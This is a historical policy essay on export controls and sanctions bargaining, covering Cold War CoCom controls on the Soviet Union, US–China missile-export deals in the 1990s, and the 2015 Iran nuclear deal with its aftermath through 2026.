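Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's work on export controls and so was judging his own programme, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson concluded more cautiously, in a 1981 book on Soviet use of Western technology, that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) cite both estimates in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom for the Texas National Security Review. They agree that the controls likely mattered but find it difficult to separate their effect from everything else that kept the West ahead.

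*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a report by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, put the West's lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years a decade later. It attributed the change largely to Western equipment. Soviet buyers had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking machinery, many of them by evading the controls through dummy companies, false licence applications and smuggling.

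The number of transistors on a leading chip was doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, a country 10 to 12 years behind makes chips with 1/32 to 1/64 as many transistors as the leader's, and a country four to six years behind makes chips with 1/4 to 1/8 as many. If the Pentagon was right, Soviet engineers had closed most of the gap but were still well behind.

Much of the Pentagon's evidence came from documents that a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, had passed to French intelligence. It was unusually good evidence of what Soviet agencies wanted and had obtained, but weaker on what the purchases were worth because, as the Pentagon acknowledged, Soviet managers tended to exaggerate their savings. The American lead also varied widely by product. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put it at three years or more for internal memory and over ten for high-performance magnetic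 storage. None of these estimates shows how far behind the Soviet Union would have been if it had been free to buy Western technology.

The best-known failure of the controls was the Toshiba–Kongsberg case. In 1987 American investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned down the Soviet buyers before but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, agreed to sell after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment.

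The controls put no limit on the number of Soviet weapons, so they could at most affect their quality. Soviet strategic warheads more than doubled in number between 1972 and 1980, while CoCom was in place throughout.

### Why Soviet industry struggled with Western technology

Many Western analysts thought that the Soviet economy held back Soviet technology more than CoCom did. Gustafson (1981) argued in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that obstacles inside the Soviet Union "dwarf" the effects of even the strictest embargo. Imported equipment had lasting value only if Soviet engineers could learn from it, spread it to other factories and improve on it. In most civilian industries they had a poor record of doing so.

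Soviet industry had trouble using imported technology, in the first place because the state rewarded managers for meeting production quotas, and installing a new process could disrupt production for months. Soviet firms also had few direct links with other industries that might supply parts or adopt their ideas. By some estimates, every rouble of imported equipment required another five roubles of spending on buildings, supporting machinery and training. At one chemical plant, Soviet managers made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning three times counterclockwise.

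Soviet engineers copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they included its American part number in their own, and their chips went into military equipment. But by the time they had copied a design and built a factory to produce it, Western companies had moved on to newer ones. The Pentagon, which wanted tighter controls, also blamed weak incentives, bureaucracy and secrecy for the Soviet Union's continuing dependence on Western ideas.

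This argument is weaker for weapons than for the economy as a whole. Gustafson found that Soviet engineers learned well from foreign technology in the military industries, where they were already skilled and got priority for money and materials. He thought the case for export controls was clear in those industries. So a state that cannot make a good civilian computer may still use a foreign milling machine very well in a naval shipyard.

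### Trade as a concession during détente

Henry Kissinger wanted to make trade depend on Soviet conduct, a policy he called linkage. He thought Moscow should receive economic benefits as political relations improved, and would then have something to lose if it misbehaved. The Congressional Research Service (1973) described the May 1972 summit, where Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, as the point when diplomacy and economics became linked.

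In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. The United States promised to seek to lower tariffs on Soviet goods to the rates most other countries received, and it opened the way to government-backed loans. The Soviet Union agreed to pay $722 million by 2001 to settle its debts from the Second World War, though most of the payments depended on the lower tariffs. The agreement did not limit any weapons, so the United States was easing trade restrictions in return for money and, it hoped, goodwill.

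Nixon could not lower the tariffs without Congress, where Senator Henry Jackson wanted to add a condition about emigration. That summer the Soviet government had imposed a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, most of them Jews. Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment that would deny normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

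Kissinger tried to settle the matter through private assurances from the Soviet government. In October 1974 Jackson announced that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote to Kissinger denying that his government had promised this. Congress then passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment and separately capped new loans to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. President Ford signed the amendment into law on 3 January 1975. A week later the Soviet government told the United States that it would not bring the trade agreement into force on these terms.

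Jackson's supporters could point out that pressure had worked for a time, because Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973 and let about 35,000 Jews leave that year. But the number fell to about 13,000 in 1975. The amendment turned a quiet understanding into a public demand about how the Soviet government treated its citizens, and in return offered fewer loans than Moscow had expected. It also showed that an American president may be unable to deliver the relief he has promised, whereas the usual commitment problem is whether the side that grows stronger will keep its promises.

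The amendment covered tariffs and loans but left export licences under the president's control, so sales of restricted technology kept growing. CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, roughly a tenfold increase after inflation. Computers made up 63% of the 1977 total. In March 1972, despite opposition from the Defense and Commerce departments, Nixon dropped American objections to another CoCom member's sale of chipmaking technology to Poland, the first such sale to the Soviet bloc.

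*U.S. Technology Exchange with the Soviet Union* (Wolf, 1974) examined whether Washington should relax controls, at what price and in exchange for what. In practice, officials mostly decided on licences one at a time, based on each product's technical details and whether the buyer could get it elsewhere. It is difficult to obtain a large concession in return for a long series of small approvals.

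### The ball-bearing grinders

The most controversial approval came in August 1972, when the Commerce Department let the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont sell the Soviet Union 168 precision machines for making tiny ball bearings. Such bearings go into civilian aircraft and into the gyroscopes that guide long-range missiles. The department had revoked similar licences in 1961 because of the missile use.

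GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review by congressional auditors, traced how the government changed its mind. Four months before approval, a committee from several departments unanimously recommended refusing the licences. The White House received this advice just before Nixon left for Moscow and did not act on it. After he returned, officials reopened the case on the grounds that foreign companies sold comparable machines. A Commerce Department technician visited a Swiss factory, saw American and Swiss grinders working side by side and judged them equivalent. The Pentagon then dropped its objection without asking whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling.

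The officials knew the export carried a military risk because the grinders would probably ease a Soviet shortage of precision bearings. Nixon's own policy also called for disregarding foreign competition when an export would contribute significantly to Soviet weapons. GAO says that licensing officials throughout the 1970s knew the White House favoured trade as a tool of foreign policy, but it does not show that Nixon approved the grinders as a reward for SALT I.

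Less than a year after the approval, the Soviet Union began testing missiles with multiple warheads, and critics accused the U.S. government of having made those missiles possible. The critics were probably exaggerating. Gustafson reports that American intelligence agencies thought the grinders had arrived too late to be crucial, that the Soviet Union already owned similar ones from other countries, and that better ones were on the market by then. Still, the grinders may have helped the Soviet Union produce accurate guidance systems in larger numbers. SALT I did not restrict this, because it froze the number of launchers but did not limit missile accuracy.

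### Did easier trade buy any arms control?

According to Lind and Mastanduno, State Department officials at times favoured easing technology controls to encourage the Soviet Union to agree to arms control. Their source is a 2023 interview with a former Carter administration official, and they do not name any limit Moscow accepted in return.

The public record contains no clear example of the Soviet Union accepting lower limits on its weapons in return for trade. Moscow signed SALT I mainly to get limits on American missile defences, and did so before the United States approved the grinder licences and signed the trade agreement. Brezhnev wanted Western machinery and grain, so the prospect of trade probably made the summit more attractive to him, but this doesn't show that it lowered any limit on Soviet weapons.

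The collapse of the trade agreement is better evidence. In November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the main ceiling for SALT II. Moscow rejected the American trade terms less than two months later but did not withdraw from the ceiling, which went into the 1979 treaty. If Moscow had accepted the ceiling in exchange for eased trade, it should have wanted to reopen that part of the deal.

President Carter's decision in April 1979 to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass looks more like a trade. He had blocked the sale in July 1978, after the Soviet authorities put dissidents on trial, and he reversed that decision two months before he and Brezhnev signed SALT II. The timing suggests a link to the treaty, but the treaty's main terms were largely settled by April, and a French company got the computer contract.

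Arms control also went ahead without any easing of export controls. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, when American controls were strict and Congress was furious about the Toshiba sale. Both superpowers had broadly observed SALT II in the early 1980s, while Washington was tightening its restrictions. Moscow limited its weapons when it got limits on American weapons in return or had its own reasons to cut, though easier trade may have improved the mood of some negotiations.

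### Tightening after Afghanistan and Poland

On 4 January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Some of the troops had arrived in trucks from the Kama River plant, which American companies had helped to equip in the 1970s under licences that Nixon's government approved.

The suspension came too late for some sales. GAO describes one company that had received licences in 1978 to sell the Soviet Union technical data on protective coatings for engine parts. When the government suspended the licences, the company said it had already handed over all the data and part of the training. Most of the related equipment had not yet shipped, so the government could still withhold it. The Pentagon had essentially the same information when it approved the licences as when it later asked for them to be revoked.

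Reagan wanted stricter controls before the next crisis. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow* quotes Lawrence Brady, a Commerce Department official, who told senators in September 1981 that the government might have to tighten controls. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the administration had proposed a package of measures after the CIA described the scale of Soviet acquisitions.

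In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law. Reagan imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and in June 1982 he extended them to European companies that were using American technology to build a gas pipeline from Siberia. America's allies were outraged. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November. The allies were more willing to tighten CoCom's rules, and did so at meetings over the next few years.

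Exporters complained that Washington turned trade on and off like a light switch. George Shultz, then a business executive and later Reagan's secretary of state from 1982, used the phrase as the title of an article in May 1979, before the invasion of Afghanistan. Companies could not plan around licences that might be withdrawn after a trial or an invasion, and Soviet buyers had good reason to look elsewhere. In 1979 the United States sold the Soviet Union $183 million of high-technology goods, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan together sold it.

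Washington and its allies broadly eased their controls in 1990, once the Soviet threat to Europe was clearly receding. According to the Heritage Foundation, President George H. W. Bush proposed sweeping cuts to the controls that May, and the allies agreed in June to lift many of them. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not target specific countries and lets each member decide on its own exports.

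### How far the comparison with China holds

Lind and Mastanduno draw three warnings from CoCom for American controls on China: lists of restricted goods tend to grow, targets find ways around them, and enforcement strains alliances. The last two fit the Soviet record well. The first fits crises better than the whole period, because CoCom's embargo list shrank by more than half after the Korean War and was still far below its peak in 1976. Pressure to restrict more goods is real, but the allies were able to resist it.

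The most important difference is that China can do more with the technology it gets than the Soviet Union could. Soviet factories struggled to copy Western products, while Chinese companies compete in world markets and have built leading industries in solar panels and batteries, partly by learning from foreigners. Gustafson's test, whether the buyer can absorb a technology and improve on it, therefore favours tighter controls on China than on most of Soviet industry. It also suggests that the controls will lose their effect sooner, because China is better able to replace what it cannot buy.

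Lind and Mastanduno suggest that today's chip controls may speed up Chinese innovation by forcing engineers to make do with less. This is possible, but China was spending heavily on its own chip industry before the main controls began, and it is hard to know how fast its companies would have moved with unlimited access to American chips. Older chips also use more electricity and cost more to run for the same work.

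Allied unity is harder to achieve now. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded a tenth of the CoCom members' trade, and most of them feared a Soviet attack. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and only some of these governments see it as a direct military threat. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom because a formal body would force countries to choose a side, and some might refuse.

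China can also retaliate with export controls of its own, and has already restricted mineral exports in response to American controls. The Soviet Union sold gas to Europe but had little leverage over American manufacturers, so the United States could grant or withhold technology without much fear for its own supplies. The United States and China can now each offer to ease restrictions on the other, an exchange with no close Cold War precedent.

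## US–China deals on missile exports in the 1990s

Between 1992 and 2000 the United States and China made three deals in which China promised to limit its missile exports and the United States lifted sanctions that blocked exports of satellites and other advanced goods to China. These sanctions penalised China for arming other countries, so China could hope to end them by changing what it sold. CoCom's controls, by contrast, had aimed to slow the Soviet Union's own military.

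### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its annex lists everything the regime controls, in two categories. Category I covers complete missiles that can carry 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 km, as well as their major subsystems and the plants that make them. Members are expected to refuse almost all sales of these items. They have more discretion over Category II, which covers the components, materials and equipment that go into such missiles.

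Kan (2015) points out in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* that the regime has no legal authority. The United States therefore added its own penalties in 1990, with a law that requires sanctions on foreign companies that knowingly help a non-member build missiles above the threshold. The president can waive the sanctions.

A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so its advertised range can mislead. China developed the M-11 missile for export and advertised it as carrying 800 kg for 290 km, which Chinese officials said put it below the limit. American officials replied that it could fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg load.

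Chinese officials also thought the regime unfair. Nobody had consulted them about it, and it did not restrict strike aircraft, which the United States sold in large numbers and which can deliver a larger payload more accurately than missiles can. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), which draws partly on interviews with officials from both countries, found that few people in China accepted that there was an international norm against selling missiles.

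### Satellite launches as an incentive

In March 1988 American officials discovered that China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 medium-range missiles. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said after visiting Beijing that September that Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, had privately promised no more such sales to the Middle East. Carlucci had told Deng that the Reagan administration would license American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. The Americans hoped that launch fees would replace China's income from selling missiles.

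China charged $15 million to $30 million for a launch, while its missile sale to Saudi Arabia reportedly brought in about $3 billion, as much as 100 to 200 launches would. Carlucci had also failed to establish which missiles the promise covered, so US officials did not know whether it applied to the M-11 or to the M-9, a 600 km missile that Syria had arranged to buy.

After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States suspended satellite exports to China, and Congress put the suspension into law the next year. Presidents could waive it for particular satellites, and Bush and Clinton did so 13 times. The United States imposed the missile sanctions of the 1990s in addition to this suspension.

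### The written pledge of 1992

On 27 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions on two Chinese aerospace companies for sending M-11 missile technology to Pakistan. The sanctions took effect in June and stopped exports of satellites, high-speed computers and missile equipment, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology of the satellite trade.

In November 1991, Secretary of State James Baker made the first public visit to Beijing by a senior American official since the 1989 Tiananmen killings. After hours of argument over wording, he announced that China "intended to adhere" to the guidelines and parameters of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and that he understood this to cover the M-9 and M-11 missiles. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that China "may consider observing" them. The United States asked for the promise in writing. China sent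 the letter in February 1992, after President Bush met Premier Li Peng at the United Nations, and Bush waived the sanctions on 23 March.

Baker told Congress that China had specifically agreed to apply the guidelines to both missiles. Years later he told Medeiros that the pledge clearly covered the M-9 but probably not the M-11. China's conduct fitted that reading. It cancelled its M-9 contract with Syria, though it had already taken a down payment. But it delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center.

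Two months before the delivery, Bush had agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. The Chinese government regarded this as a breach of a 1982 communiqué in which the United States had promised to reduce its arms sales to the island gradually. Medeiros thinks China probably delivered the M-11s in retaliation. From then on, Chinese negotiators regularly answered complaints about missiles by raising Taiwan.

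### The joint statement of 1994

The Clinton administration imposed a second round of sanctions on 24 August 1993. The State Department found enough evidence to say that China had sent Pakistan M-11 components, but not enough to say that it had sent whole missiles, a finding that would have required heavier penalties. The CIA believed that whole missiles had arrived.

American satellite makers lobbied against the sanctions, and the administration soon began to relax them without a new promise from China. By early 1994 it had approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted commercial communications satellites. China agreed to resume talks but made no concessions. The negotiations made progress only after June 1994, when Clinton stopped making China's normal trade terms depend on its human rights record.

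On 4 October the two governments issued a joint statement. The United States would lift the sanctions, and China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that the test was how much energy the missile could generate, whatever range its maker advertised. This settled the argument over the M-11. The ban was also stricter than the regime, which leaves members some room to approve a sale. The Los Angeles Times' *China and Arms* put the value of the satellites China could now buy at hundreds of millions of dollars.

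The resulting ban applied to complete missiles and left components for later talks. It also provided for no inspections, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to catch violations. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which also exchanged relief for restraint, did provide for inspections. Scherr (1994) reported in *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* that Secretary of State Warren Christopher called the result a "global and verifiable" ban on missiles and their components, which was an exaggeration.

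### From selling missiles to building factories

China appears to have kept its narrow 1994 promise to stop exporting complete missiles above the threshold. But its companies sold other countries the means to make missiles. They helped Pakistan build a factory near Rawalpindi that could produce a Pakistani version of the M-11. They also sold Iran machine tools, gyroscopes and test equipment for a missile with a range of 180 km. That missile was below the threshold, but Iran could use much of the equipment to make longer-range missiles. A factory may be worth more to the buyer than a shipment of missiles, because it can keep producing them after the supplier stops helping.

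In 1995 a senior Chinese diplomat, Liu Huaqiu, told American officials that China's promise to follow the regime's "guidelines and parameters" had never included the annex. The annex lists the controlled items, so Chinese companies could sell missile parts and machinery while their government said it was keeping its promise.

American officials did little to settle whether China's commitment covered the annex. According to Kan, the State Department said in 1996 that China had committed itself to both the guidelines and the annex, but a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had argued the opposite to Congress. In the joint statement from Clinton's October 1997 meeting with President Jiang Zemin, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, China again reaffirmed only the "guidelines and parameters". Medeiros faults Chinese officials for making vague promises and then interpreting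 them narrowly, and American officials for overselling each promise at home, so that every later sale looked like a flagrant violation.

### The exchange of November 2000

On 21 November 2000 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that China had "no intention to assist, in any way" the development of missiles above the threshold by any country. It promised to publish a list of controlled items, including civilian goods with missile uses, and to require licences for exporting them. The promise covered the parts and machinery that the 1994 statement had left out.

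On the same day, the United States waived sanctions for earlier Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000) prints both governments' statements. The administration had held up satellite licences for several months and now agreed to resume processing them, but did not promise to approve them. It punished the Pakistani and Iranian buyers but not the Chinese sellers. The waiver also covered the complete M-11 missiles, because the administration had now determined, eight years after the delivery, that China had sent them.

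The deal lasted a little over nine months. In early 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of missile parts to Pakistan, and talks in Beijing that August failed to settle the matter. On 1 September the George W. Bush administration imposed two years of sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. Because American law defines the target of such sanctions very broadly in China's case, the penalty stopped satellite exports to the whole country. New sanctions on the state arms company Norinco in 2003 extended the ban for two more years.

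China did publish its control list, modelled on the regime's own, in August 2002, as the two governments prepared for a summit. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members had not admitted it when Kan wrote in 2015. The Arms Control Association says China has considerably improved its export laws. Enforcement was weaker, and American intelligence agencies reported that Chinese suppliers, most of them private, were still selling missile-related items to Pakistan in 2011.

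### Why China changed what it sold

American pressure clearly mattered. Chinese officials had barely studied missile exports as a security problem before Washington complained. Medeiros gives American diplomacy a large role in the change. His later book does too, according to the summary in the Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*. In 1991 China's launch companies also depended heavily on American satellites, so the sanctions threatened a growing business.

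It is harder to show that China restrained its exports in return for satellites and computers. In 1991 Deng wanted to end China's isolation and restart his economic reforms, and a successful visit by Baker strengthened him against conservative rivals. The 1994 talks stalled while Clinton offered economic concessions and succeeded after he dropped a political demand. In early 1998 American officials proposed a much larger package, with more satellite launches, a blanket waiver of the 1989 suspension and support for China's membership of the regime, but China turned it down. At a summit a few months later, China promised to stop exports that could help Pakistan's ballistic missile programme, and Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan.

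That promise did not hold either. According to Gary Samore, who worked on proliferation in Clinton's White House, Chinese companies began to "ramp up" their help to Pakistan in late 1998. India had tested nuclear weapons that May, which gave China a reason to strengthen Pakistan. After NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999, China froze its arms control talks with the United States.

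Selling complete missiles had also become less profitable. The Iran–Iraq war was over, cheap Russian weapons had flooded the market, and the Chinese government had capped profits on arms exports at 5%. Giving up those sales cost China less in 1994 than it would have in 1988, which may be one reason it kept that promise better than the others.

The deal of 2000 is the best argument for easing satellite restrictions, because Washington withheld licences for months and released them in return for specific new rules. Even then, the promise of more licences did not stop the shipments to Pakistan. Some Chinese negotiators and officers seem to have wanted American restraint in return for their own. In 1998 the two governments discussed a trade in which China would end missile cooperation with Iran and the United States would not sell Taiwan the most capable missile defences. They failed to agree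 because China wanted the ban to cover all missile defences.

### Satellite launches and China's own missiles

The deals restricted only what China sold abroad. China could still build as many missiles as it liked for its own forces. In spring 1996 it fired M-9s, the type it had agreed not to sell to Syria, into the sea near Taiwan's two busiest ports.

Many members of Congress came to believe that the satellite trade was improving China's missile forces. China had developed its Long March space rockets from ballistic missiles, and the same organisations built both. The CIA compared 11 kinds of technology used in the rockets and the missiles, and judged six to be the same, four to be similar, and only the warhead to be unique to missiles.

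The dispute concerned what American engineers did after launches failed. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded with a satellite built by the American company Hughes aboard, and in February 1996 another Long March failure destroyed a satellite built by Loral. Insurers wanted outside experts to confirm that China had found the faults. The Pentagon later concluded that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers how to correct their calculations of the forces on a rocket in flight. Loral led a review of the second failure and gave the Chinese its report before consulting the State Department. Loral said Chinese investigators had found the cause, a bad solder joint, by themselves.

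In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox released its report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The Cox Report concluded that Loral and Hughes had broken export law and made Chinese rockets more reliable, and that China could use the lessons in future missiles. It also judged that China could adapt the guidance system examined in the Loral review for use in a planned mobile ICBM.

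The Chinese government published a rebuttal that July, *Facts Speak Louder Than Words and Lies Will Collapse by Themselves*. Chinese leaders resented the suggestion that their engineers could not have succeeded alone. Some Americans had also doubted that the damage was great. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that any help had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists argued that the space rockets were longer than missiles and flexed more in flight, so solutions to their problems did not carry over neatly. Loral and Hughes denied breaking the law. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002 without admitting the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. Hughes and Boeing acknowledged that assisting a launch operator could aid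 missile development.

China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. This is consistent with the Cox Report but does not prove it, because Chinese engineers could also have learned from their own investigations. The evidence is strongest that they learned better ways to find faults and check their designs. The Pentagon thought that Hughes's part in this had probably not changed the military balance between the two countries. When Washington cut off satellites in 2001, China kept whatever it had learned, but its commercial launch business stopped. In October 2003 the Congressional Research Service reported that China had not launched a commercial satellite since 2000.

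## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) exchanged sanctions relief for limits that inspectors could check by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium. The missile deals of the 1990s, by contrast, relied on phrases that each government could interpret in its own way. Iran concluded the nuclear deal in Vienna on 14 July with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

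The deal was mainly about enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, some research reactors need 20%, and weapons need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce all of these, so a country that can make its own reactor fuel is part of the way to a bomb. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. American intelligence agencies believe that Iran had a weapons programme but halted it in late 2003.

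Iran had suspended enrichment once before the 2015 deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, it did so in October 2003 under an agreement with France, Germany and Britain, then announced in January 2006 that it would resume work on centrifuges. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, and the United States and the EU later added much harsher ones on Iran's banks and oil sales.

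### The limits

The "before" figures below come from *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

| | Before the deal | Limit | How long the limit was to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at the main Natanz plant | 16,428 | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Centrifuges at Fordow, built inside a mountain | 2,710 | 1,044, none enriching uranium | 15 years |
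| Highest enrichment level | 5% (20% until January 2014) | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | about 5,600 kg, in gas form | 202.8 kg (300 kg of gas) | 15 years |

Iran gave up less working capacity than the totals suggest. Under a 2013 interim agreement, only 9,156 of the Natanz machines were enriching uranium, and Iran had never fed uranium into the 1,008 more advanced centrifuges there. But Iran did cut its stockpile, shipping out 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017).

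The deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges rather than destroy them. Iran moved them into a hall at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran also had to remove the central vessel of an unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, and fill the vessel's openings with concrete.

Inspectors could visit Natanz every day, and electronic seals and enrichment monitors sent them data between visits. The inspectors were also to track the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25, partly because a secret plant would need both.

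### Breakout time

American negotiators judged the limits by breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and wanted to extend it to at least a year. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, said a year would leave time for an international response. The deal does not specify a breakout time, but the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) reports that the deal's limits would have kept it at a year or more for at least a decade.

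A rough calculation gives much the same answer. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, it takes about 5,400 units to turn natural uranium into the 28 kg or so of uranium enriched to 90% that a bomb needs. One of Iran's oldest centrifuges does perhaps 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. Producing the permitted stockpile had already taken about 940 units, which leaves about 4,460, or just under a year of work for those centrifuges.

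Before the deal, Iran had so much low-enriched uranium that enriching enough for a bomb would have taken only about 2,200 more separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The centrifuges then running at Natanz and Fordow could have done that work in about three months.

The calculation also shows why the cap on enrichment mattered. By the time uranium reaches 3.67%, the centrifuges have done about three-fifths of the work of getting it to 90%. At 20% they have done about nine-tenths, and at 60% nearly all of it.

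Breakout time measured only part of the danger. It was based on Iran using plants that inspectors were watching, but American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Iran would also have needed about a year to design and build the rest of the weapon, though it could have done so while enriching the uranium. One State Department official admitted that the measure was also useful for "selling" the deal politically.

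### Sanctions relief and snapback

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. The deal took effect on 18 October 2015, and Iran spent the next three months removing centrifuges and reducing its stockpile of enriched uranium. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed each step in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), and the main sanctions ended the same day.

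- The Security Council's seven earlier resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme lapsed, although a new one kept some restrictions.
- The EU ended its sanctions on Iranian banking, shipping, insurance and oil.
- The United States stopped applying many of its sanctions on foreign companies that did business with Iran. It also allowed sales of passenger aircraft and imports of Iranian carpets and food. Most American companies still could not trade with Iran.

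The deal scheduled further relief for October 2023, when the EU was to end its remaining nuclear sanctions and the US government was to ask Congress to repeal some American ones. In October 2025, the Security Council was to stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. Under the deal, the United States promised only to "cease the application" of its sanctions for the time being, which left the underlying laws in place.

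The deal also had a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions. A government that thought Iran was cheating would first take its complaint through about 35 days of talks. If it was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief.

Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under the deal, however, the Security Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so any permanent member could restore the sanctions alone by vetoing the continuation. Iran had no equivalent power. If the United States broke its promises, Iran's remedy was to stop keeping its own, and the text records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds for doing so.

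### American withdrawal and Iran's response

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal. He objected that its limits expired and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Two weeks later the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) found Iran within the limits on centrifuges and enrichment, with 123.9 kg of enriched uranium against the permitted 202.8 kg. In August, after the first American sanctions had returned, the IAEA (2018) reported 139.4 kg.

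The United States had restored the rest of its sanctions by November. European governments stayed in the deal and tried to keep trade going, but their largest companies would not risk losing access to American banks and customers. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in spring 2018 to, by most estimates, less than half a million by late 2019.

Iran waited a year and then began to break the limits in steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level. In November 2020 it began to enrich uranium in 174 advanced centrifuges at the main Natanz plant, as the IAEA (2020) verified. It resumed enriching to 20% in January 2021, after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and went to 60% that April, after an explosion at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks.

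President Biden tried and failed to revive the deal. In March 2022 a State Department official said breakout time was as little as a week. By May 2025 Iran had over 9,200 kg of enriched uranium in total, about 45 times the deal's limit, including more than 400 kg enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran had also removed the monitoring equipment that the deal required, so inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges it was making.

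### War and the return of UN sanctions

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, partly on security grounds. That concern fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that information from inspections can help an attacker, though Iran also had a lot to hide by then.

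Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, before their right to restore UN sanctions was due to expire on 18 October. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed in the Security Council on 19 September, and the old sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China called the move invalid but could not stop it. The procedure worked, but it did not restore any limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and American sanctions had already been cutting Iran's trade for seven years.

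On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time starting a much wider war. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war to 18 June. The memorandum again exchanged relief for restraint, but it let Iran export oil at once, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026), whereas the 2015 deal required Iran to act first. Officials told reporters that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and that the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement and missed the 17 August deadline.

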